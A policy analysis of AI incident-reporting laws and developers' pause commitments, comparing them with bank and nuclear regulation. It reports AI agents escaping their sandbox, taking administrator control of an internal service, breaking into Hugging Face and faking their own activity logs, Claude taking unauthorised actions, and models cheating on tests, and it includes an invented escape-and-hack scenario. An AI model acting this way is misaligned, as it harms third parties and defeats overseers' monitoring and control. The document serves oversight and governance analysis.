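If a model attacks a bank or hospital supplier, the victim has its own reporting duties, just as it would if the attacker were a person.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from state public-records law | In force since January 2026 |
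| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from state public-records law | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical-infrastructure disruption, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | AI Act confidentiality rules | Signatories only; Commission enforcement of the Act's duties since August 2026 |
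| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Financial firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; update 72 hours later; final report a month after that | National financial supervisor | Professional secrecy | Applies since January 2025 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Covered organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or authority | Limited sharing, but authorities may inform the public | Due in national law by October 2024; some countries were late |
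| US securities disclosure (2023 rule) | Listed company decides that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | Investors and the public | None; the US Attorney General can allow a delay for security reasons | In force since December 2023 |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting (CIRCIA, 2022) | Covered organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Exempt from public-records laws | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
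| US health-data rules (HIPAA) | Discovery of a breach of unsecured patient data | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | Patients and the health department; also local media for large breaches | Health department lists breaches affecting 500 or more people | In force |

CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and later delayed the final version until May 2026. Companies need to check whether that rule has taken effect and covers them before they plan around the 72-hour duty.

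### An invented break-in

Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model that should have no internet access. The model gets onto the internet and breaks into two companies' systems. One company is a publicly traded American supplier that stores patient records for hospitals in New York and has a Belgian subsidiary. The model copies the records of 20,000 American patients and interrupts the Belgian subsidiary's service. The other company is a German bank, whose payments stop for several hours. Nobody is injured.

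The bank notices at 9 a.m. and classifies the incident as major at 11. The supplier finds the intrusion at noon and decides on Wednesday that it is material to investors. The developer discovers its model's role at noon the following Monday, February 8. These are the deadlines for each report, ignoring time zones.

| Due | Report |
|---|---|
| Monday, February 1, 3 p.m. | Bank's first notice to its supervisor (DORA) |
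| Tuesday, February 2, noon | Belgian subsidiary's early warning (NIS2) |
| Thursday, February 4, noon | Subsidiary's fuller notification (NIS2); supplier's report to CISA, if the final rule is in effect and covers it |
| Thursday, February 4, 3 p.m. | Bank's update (DORA) |
| Tuesday, February 9 | Supplier's public filing (US securities rule) |
| Thursday, February 11, noon | Developer's report to New York, if this is a critical safety incident |
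| Saturday, February 13 | Developer's report to the AI Office, if it has signed the Code and the incident counts as a cyber breach |
| Tuesday, February 23 | Developer's report to Cal OES, if this is a critical safety incident |
| Friday, April 2 | Supplier's notice to the hospitals (HIPAA) |
| Tuesday, June 1 | Hospitals' notice to patients, if the supplier told them on April 2 (HIPAA) |

The bank reports within hours but doesn't know that an AI model attacked it. The developer knows, but may not have to report to California or New York because nobody was hurt. It could also dispute its duty to report in Europe by arguing that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it never put on the market. Patients might wait four months for news that investors received in eight days. European patients would be better protected, at least on paper. If the model had copied Belgian records, the EU's data-protection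 law would normally have required the hospitals to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

The answer would change if a patient came to harm because a hospital could not open a record. The developer would then have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But the hospital would know about the injury first, and the developer's reporting period would not start until the news reached it. The period would probably start earlier in New York than in California, because a reasonable belief is enough to start it. New York's Act might not apply, however. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, and the developer could say that it was testing this one in California. The state could answer that a model running commands on a New York company's servers is operating there.

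### The Hugging Face incident

The real case took more than two months to develop. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its training runs began leaving notes for one another in May 2026 through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. By May 26, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that installation offline, reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on July 6, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

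Agents escaped again on July 8, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the work.

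Hugging Face detected the attack itself. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had told law enforcement, which a later letter from the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues (2026) identifies as the FBI. The company promised to contact anyone affected but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on July 19, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI told the public on July 21. In updates to that statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models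 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

### Why SB 53 was held not to apply

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the agency as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

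Nobody had died or been injured, and no one suggested damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED therefore reads too much into the exclusion when it explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably satisfied this part of the definition. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, and thought a materially increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, given the limited damage.

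The case for coverage is stronger than when they wrote in July, when outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape", which a lawyer could cite as evidence of increased risk. Cal OES's reading is still defensible, but the question is closer than Snow's answer suggested.

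A company should not have to settle such a question before it reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting is meant to produce the information that these definitions require a company to have already. Even when SB 53 does require a report, the report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified, a "short and plain statement", and whether the event involved internal use. It does not have to explain how hard the model's isolation was to break or how long the company took to notice.

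Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap, but on OpenAI's terms. METR and Redwood agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

### Which near misses to report

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. The Next Web reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not include what responders found on July 5, because the system the agents had taken over belonged to OpenAI.

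If the law had covered that discovery and used New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on July 8, the day the agents got out again. An official who received it that afternoon could hardly have prevented the attack. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' notes to one another. If the company had been required to explain the July 5 compromise to a regulator, someone senior might have asked about the notes before testing resumed.

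The objection to a broad rule is that if companies reported every attempt, officials would miss the serious ones. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as present in all current frontier language models, and it reviewed millions of model runs after the incident. In Carnegie's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues count how to sort incident information among California's main design choices. One workable test would be whether a model got past a barrier that the developer relied on to protect outsiders, even if it did no harm. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and the details once they have contained the problem, with periodic reports for less urgent matters.

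*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 that include wider incident reporting, but California's legislature would have to turn them into law.

### Passing findings between regulators

Cal OES or California's Attorney General may, but need not, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. SB 53 does not include summaries of internal-use risk among the documents they may pass on, although news of a trigger would probably appear in those summaries first. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, while New York's may consider them.

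Developers have a fair claim to protect details of their models and tests, but a banking regulator rarely needs those details to learn which defences are likely to fail. Classified information is harder to handle. If a government test draws on intelligence about a weapon or a foreign hacking group, most staff at a health or banking regulator will lack the clearance to read the result. An agency can write an unclassified version, but that takes time, and the agency may leave out details a hospital needs in order to act.

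Public-records law can make officials reluctant to share these reports. California and New York both exempt them from disclosure, and New York extends its exemption to copies it sends to other government bodies. But a state cannot decide what a federal agency releases, so any protection for a federal agency's copy would depend on the exemptions in federal law.

Publicity can also help attackers. The flaws in Artifactory may have affected JFrog's other customers, so they needed a warning. But a full description before a fix was ready would have shown criminals what to exploit. Companies usually tell the software's maker first and publish once a fix exists. In the meantime, a regulator could tell banks to restrict a product without explaining how to attack it. Similarly, the US securities rule requires a listed company to describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but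 lets it leave out technical details that would impede its response.

The public will get less information than regulators. Cal OES must publish anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. On the agency's reading of the law, that report need not mention Hugging Face. Members of the public, including victims, can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the agency is required to review only reports from developers.

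### One reporting point or several

In the hypothetical break-in, no single authority is sure to receive both the bank's report and the supplier's. An office that received both might notice the same internet addresses or stolen passwords and connect the attacks before the developer did. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar arrangement, with the EU's cybersecurity agency running a single entry point for reports under DORA, NIS2 and the data-protection law. The single entry point would also spare a company from filling in several forms while still trying to remove an intruder.

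Separate reports have advantages too. A bank's supervisor may need to act within hours to keep payments moving, and cannot wait for a central office to decide whether an incident matters. A central store of reports would also list weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so a federal system could leave Cal OES with less information than it gets now.

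A shared form sent to every relevant regulator at once would keep most of the benefits of both approaches, as long as each regulator kept its own deadline and its right to question the company. The form should ask whether an AI model was involved and, if the company knows, whose it was. The form still would not reach the victims of an attack, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to notify a company when the developer's model has broken into its systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its model to the break-in, but a developer that said nothing would break either law's reporting rules only if the event also counted as a critical safety incident.

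## What must happen once a trigger is met

Once a developer finds that a model has met a trigger, its response can range from extra monitoring to a halt to all training. The commitment can specify that response in advance or leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. American bank and nuclear regulators have used fixed responses for decades. In 2026 the leading AI developers paused parts of their work several times, but they decided on most of those pauses at the time rather than in advance.

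### From extra safeguards to a halt

Each response addresses only some dangers. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from breaking out of its test environment.

| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, identity checks | Misuse by customers | Theft; the model's own conduct inside the company | OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |
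| Release to selected partners only | Misuse by strangers | Misuse or leaks by a partner | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Delayed release | All misuse by customers, for a time | Theft; internal use | Anthropic's hold on new frontier models |
| Limits on internal use | Accidents and sabotage inside the company | Theft | Anthropic's delay to one model's full internal deployment |
| Halt to some training | Dangerous behaviour that the training might teach | Models that already exist | Pauses at both companies after security incidents |
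| Halt to all development | Any further gain in that company's models | Existing models; rivals' models | None |

An automatic response follows from the finding that a trigger has been met, without a further decision. G42's promise to pause development if it cannot reach its required level of security is automatic in form. If the response is discretionary, someone only has to consider what to do.

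An automatic rule makes it harder for a chief executive to find a reason to carry on, and it lets staff, customers and rivals predict what will happen. But it also applies to false alarms. In the earlier hypothetical example of test error, the test flagged 90 safe models along with 80 dangerous ones. A developer could afford extra monitoring for all 170, but halting work on all of them for months would be very expensive, and more than half of that expense would come from halting safe models.

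An automatic response also shifts pressure from the decision about how to respond to the finding that triggers the response. If a positive finding means a pause, everyone who wants to avoid the pause has a reason to dispute the finding. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic under its old policy. People were still exercising judgement, but they were now doing so when they interpreted the tests.

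### Closing a failing bank

Congress created "prompt corrective action" in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. The 1991 law took away much of their discretion to do this. Its trigger is capital, meaning the part of a bank's assets funded by its owners' money instead of borrowing. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $40 million of capital has a capital ratio of 4 percent.

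Regulators calculate several ratios, some of which weight assets by risk, and the worst result determines the bank's category. The table gives the simplest ratio.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days; it may not grow freely, and needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
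| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger measure, such as ordering the bank to raise capital, merge or replace its managers; senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure of capital | The regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

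The bank's regulator can replace the last step with another course of action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees that this would better limit the losses. The two agencies must document their reasons and decide again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless both agencies certify that the bank is viable.

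The closing line is set above zero capital because a failing bank's books usually overstate the value of its assets. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $20 million of capital is solvent on paper. If its assets turn out to be worth 10 percent less than recorded, it is short by $80 million, and the deposit insurance fund usually covers most of that.

The law's first severe test was the financial crisis that began in 2007, and the results were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in *Bank Regulation* (2011). By then, more than 300 insured institutions had failed, costing the fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the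 process.

A review by three inspectors general that same year, *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation*, found that regulators had followed the rules and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. The fault therefore lay mainly in the trigger, because capital falls only after a bank admits that its loans have gone bad, and examiners had often seen the problems well before then. The GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. Most of the people it consulted still thought the process was useful because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The comparison with other failed banks also leaves out any banks that raised capital early to avoid the process.

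The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 exposed the same weakness. The bank was still well capitalised under these ratios when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, because the ratios did not count its large unrecorded losses on bonds. Regulators closed it the next day.

### Repairing or shutting down a reactor

The "technical specifications" in an American nuclear licence list equipment that must work while the reactor runs. Each item has a "limiting condition for operation", the lowest level of performance the plant may accept, together with a deadline for repair. If the operator misses the deadline, it must shut the reactor down, even if nobody has shown that an accident is likely.

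A nuclear plant may have two emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems if the grid fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors set deadlines that start when the operator finds that one generator does not work. Within an hour, staff must check that the plant's connections to the grid are sound, and repeat the check every 8 hours. Within 24 hours, they must confirm that the second generator does not have the same fault. They have 72 hours to repair the first. If they fail, they must stop the chain reaction within the next 6 hours and have the reactor cold within 36. If both generators are out, they have 2 hours to restore one.

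The deadlines reflect how likely the plant is to need the equipment before it is repaired. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 30 years. The chance of losing it in any given 72 hours is 3 ÷ (30 × 365), or about 1 in 3,650, and the second generator would still have to fail before the plant lost all its emergency power. An immediate shutdown also carries risks, because it puts the plant through a rapid change while part of its safety equipment is out of service.

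Some plants may use an approved risk calculation to extend certain deadlines, up to a limit of 30 days. The Commission can also decline to enforce a deadline if a shutdown would be more dangerous than a short extension. In both cases, the operator must justify the extra time using a method or procedure that the regulator has already accepted. If a reactor exceeds one of its "safety limits", which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, the operator must shut it down and may not restart without the Commission's permission.

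### Whether AI has the measure or the remedy

Banks and their regulators agree on how to calculate capital, even when they disagree about what a loan is worth. At a plant, an engineer can test whether a generator starts. Both regimes also include remedies that people know how to carry out. A bank can raise money or a receiver can sell the bank, and a plant's operator can repair the generator.

AI developers have no comparable measure for most capability triggers. Anthropic's trigger for automated research shows the difficulty, even though it includes a number, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

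METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gave her personal view, based on her colleagues' public findings, that it had. These people know the subject as well as anyone outside the company, and they disagreed over a gap of 0.03. An automatic rule would have made a halt depend on that disagreement.

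The most serious triggers also lack a remedy. For misuse in biology, developers can install and test filters, account checks and security controls, although nobody can guarantee that they will hold. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly "SL4", the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND and meant to withstand most operations by the world's leading state hackers. It also recommends a strong argument that a company's own insiders, including its chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Nobody knows how long that would take, so a pause that lasts until a developer can make such an argument has no foreseeable end, whereas a plant manager can usually estimate when a generator will be working again.

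AI frameworks could avoid part of this problem by using a failed protection as the trigger, as the nuclear rule does. Many AI protections are as easy to check as a generator. A developer can tell whether a monitor is reading a training run's logs, whether the run can reach the internet, and whether a product's filter is switched on. A framework could require staff to restore a failed monitor within four hours or stop the run, which would make both the measure and the remedy clear. Such a rule might have mattered at OpenAI on June 27, when staff let a test continue after a monitoring alert.

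Failed protections are a good first trigger for automatic responses, because false alarms would be rare and a halt would usually be short. But a developer could not use this kind of rule to tell when a model had become too dangerous for working protections to contain. That still requires a capability trigger and someone's judgement.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came close to an automatic rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its statement that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without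 measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also said it had found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid.

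The argument has some force, because the public gains little if a careful company's pause only sends its customers to a careless competitor. But Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected a conflict, and it conceded in the same policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive says about the company's influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff, customers and good press leads others to copy it. Amodei calls these effects "very strong". If they are, rivals might also copy a pause, at least in part. Amodei could answer that a pause requires a much bigger sacrifice than most of the practices that have spread this way. That is probably true, but it would mean that the Race to the Top is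 weakest for the measures that matter most.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no such commitment by an AI company is worth anything, and he asks why anyone else should make the promise if Anthropic can't. This also damages the credibility of other developers' frameworks, since readers now have to wonder whether any developer would keep a promise to pause once doing so required a sacrifice.

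Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, sets out what the company will do regardless of what other companies do. It also sets out more demanding standards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

### A trigger is met in November 2026

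On October 26, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In an amended version on November 2, it said that it "may imminently meet" the new policy's automated-research threshold, and in a second amendment on November 10, it said that it had. Zinner explains that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

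The policy allows a finding based on expectation, which is sensible when the evidence arrives late. Anthropic warned in the original filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and admitted in the November 2 version that this had already happened. But outsiders need to see a forecast to check it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it meant.

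For this trigger, the company plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system. The system would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. The company also wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes. These projects are substantial, but none is a pause, and the policy gives no date for completing them. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

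Even the duties with deadlines may not have applied. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It must also obtain an outside review if a report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, redacts important information. Both duties depend on a particular model, so a finding about the company's general rate of progress seems to trigger neither.

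The trigger also describes something Anthropic is trying to achieve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A bank never wants its capital to fall below 2 percent, but the event that warns Anthropic's safety staff is also good news for its investors. This is a strong reason to let someone outside the company decide what follows.

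### Which pauses had a written trigger

Both companies paused some work in 2026. According to the public accounts, most of these pauses were responses to incidents. None of the accounts cites a written trigger that required the company to stop.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated cause | Did a written trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some cyber tests; higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Three incidents in which Claude took unauthorised actions | None cited |
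| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | None cited |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | None cited |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse fell short of the company's standard | Partly: the company applied a standard, but it had not published a pass mark |
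| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment work | None cited |

Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that over the summer Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. By September 1 most of that training had resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning. In practice this was close to the nuclear model of repairing a protection before restarting. However, Anthropic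 worked out the limits after the incidents, and it had earlier argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

OpenAI's first pause had a fixed length. The second began less than three weeks after the first was due to end, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and again involved a model that had got onto the internet. A set end date helps staff plan, but reaching that date doesn't show that they have fixed the problem. A reactor operator, by contrast, can't restart until a broken generator is working again.

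OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a model with Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards for that level. The August pause came after OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical but before it confirmed the rating, so the rating may have influenced the pause, though Mills and Sabin link it to the Hugging Face attack. The clearest responses to the rating were the extra checks on Astra's users. These checks are consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, and OpenAI itself judges whether it had.

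Anthropic's hold on new releases is the closest of these pauses to a conditional commitment, because the company withheld a product when a condition was not met. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to ensure safety measures keep up with the pace of development. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision, and they cannot tell when the filters will be good enough.

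The six-week delay came 20 days after the filing that declared the research threshold met, but Amodei did not present it as a response to the filing and said that no incident had prompted it. He wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. This rule requires no test because the wait begins when a new model arrives.

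Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals have not stopped, but the estimate depends on modelling assumptions. It also measures only one benefit. Anthropic's security staff still get six more weeks to prepare before this particular model exists, which could help a good deal even if the field as a whole hardly slows. The figure is a much stronger argument against relying on one company's pauses to give everyone else more time than against the delay itself.

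Amodei does not want companies to carry this responsibility alone. He regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and favours slowing it by law. Johnson reports that he suggested two methods: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safeguards faster. Pauses under his version would be discretionary, with a federal centre deciding when one was warranted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a fuller policy on the pace of research in January 2027.

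### Escape clauses that depend on rivals

An escape clause releases a developer from its commitment in stated circumstances, most often when a rival goes ahead without similar protections. Developers usually don't know what their rivals are doing, and the clauses now in force differ in what happens in that case.

Anthropic firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic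 admits it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation.

Under OpenAI's framework, its safeguards stay in force unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it has done so and remain more protective than the other developer.

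The difference matters more as the number of rivals grows. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so each has five rivals among the signatories alone. For illustration, suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence that any one rival is careful, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of obtaining such evidence for all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With a 70 percent chance for each rival, this falls to about 17 percent. A promise that depends on strong evidence about every rival may therefore seldom apply, even if most companies behave well.

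OpenAI's rule has a different weakness. A single careless competitor can activate the clause, and being "more protective" than a careless company may not require much. If several developers had the same rule, the others could all lower their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than the least careful one. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

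Developers could narrow both kinds of clause. An outside evaluator could confirm the facts about the rival, and the release could expire after 90 days unless the company renewed it in public, as regulators must when they leave a failing bank open. Verification would help with the larger problem too, because a developer that can see its rivals have also stopped has much less reason to use an escape clause.

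### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

Companies that will not pause alone could agree to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work. All of them resume once someone has analysed the capability and adequate precautions are in place. The paper describes four ways to arrange this: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor that all the developers hire, or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett warn that some of these could conflict with competition law.

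Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including plain agreements to produce less. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers who prove a loss may recover three times its amount.

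The antitrust case against a joint pause is that it is an agreement to produce less. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the leading companies would face less competition from one another. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. Informal approval from officials may not help either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that the government had known of their scheme and gone along with it, and the Court held that this gave them no immunity. The Accord creates no legal requirements, so it would probably not protect its signatories if they agreed at one of their meetings to delay their models.

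The case for a narrow pause is that it resembles a safety standard. Industries have long agreed not to sell products that fail a test, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to such standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private standards can benefit consumers if experts set them on the merits, through procedures that keep out bias. But it upheld liability against a maker of steel conduit that had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. A large AI developer could similarly misuse a test to delay a smaller rival.

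The companies' agreement to pause would be easier to defend under antitrust law if an independent body ran the test, if the pause covered only models that failed it, and if any developer could resume as soon as it met the standard. An agreement that every company stop training for six months would be much harder to defend. Using one auditor for all the companies does not remove the antitrust risk, because courts can find a conspiracy among competitors who coordinate through a common partner.

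A developer that decides alone to pause makes no agreement, even if others later do the same, but its public statements can still create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. A published promise to delay if competitors do the same loosely resembles such an invitation. Anthropic's clause concerns levels of protection, whereas Valassis wanted higher prices, but a lawyer would still want to keep any discussion of launch dates separate from the clause.

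European law is somewhat more permissive. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction is indispensable and some competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, partly because of its environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers on a minimum level of safety would probably be easier to justify under Article 101 than an agreement on a maximum.

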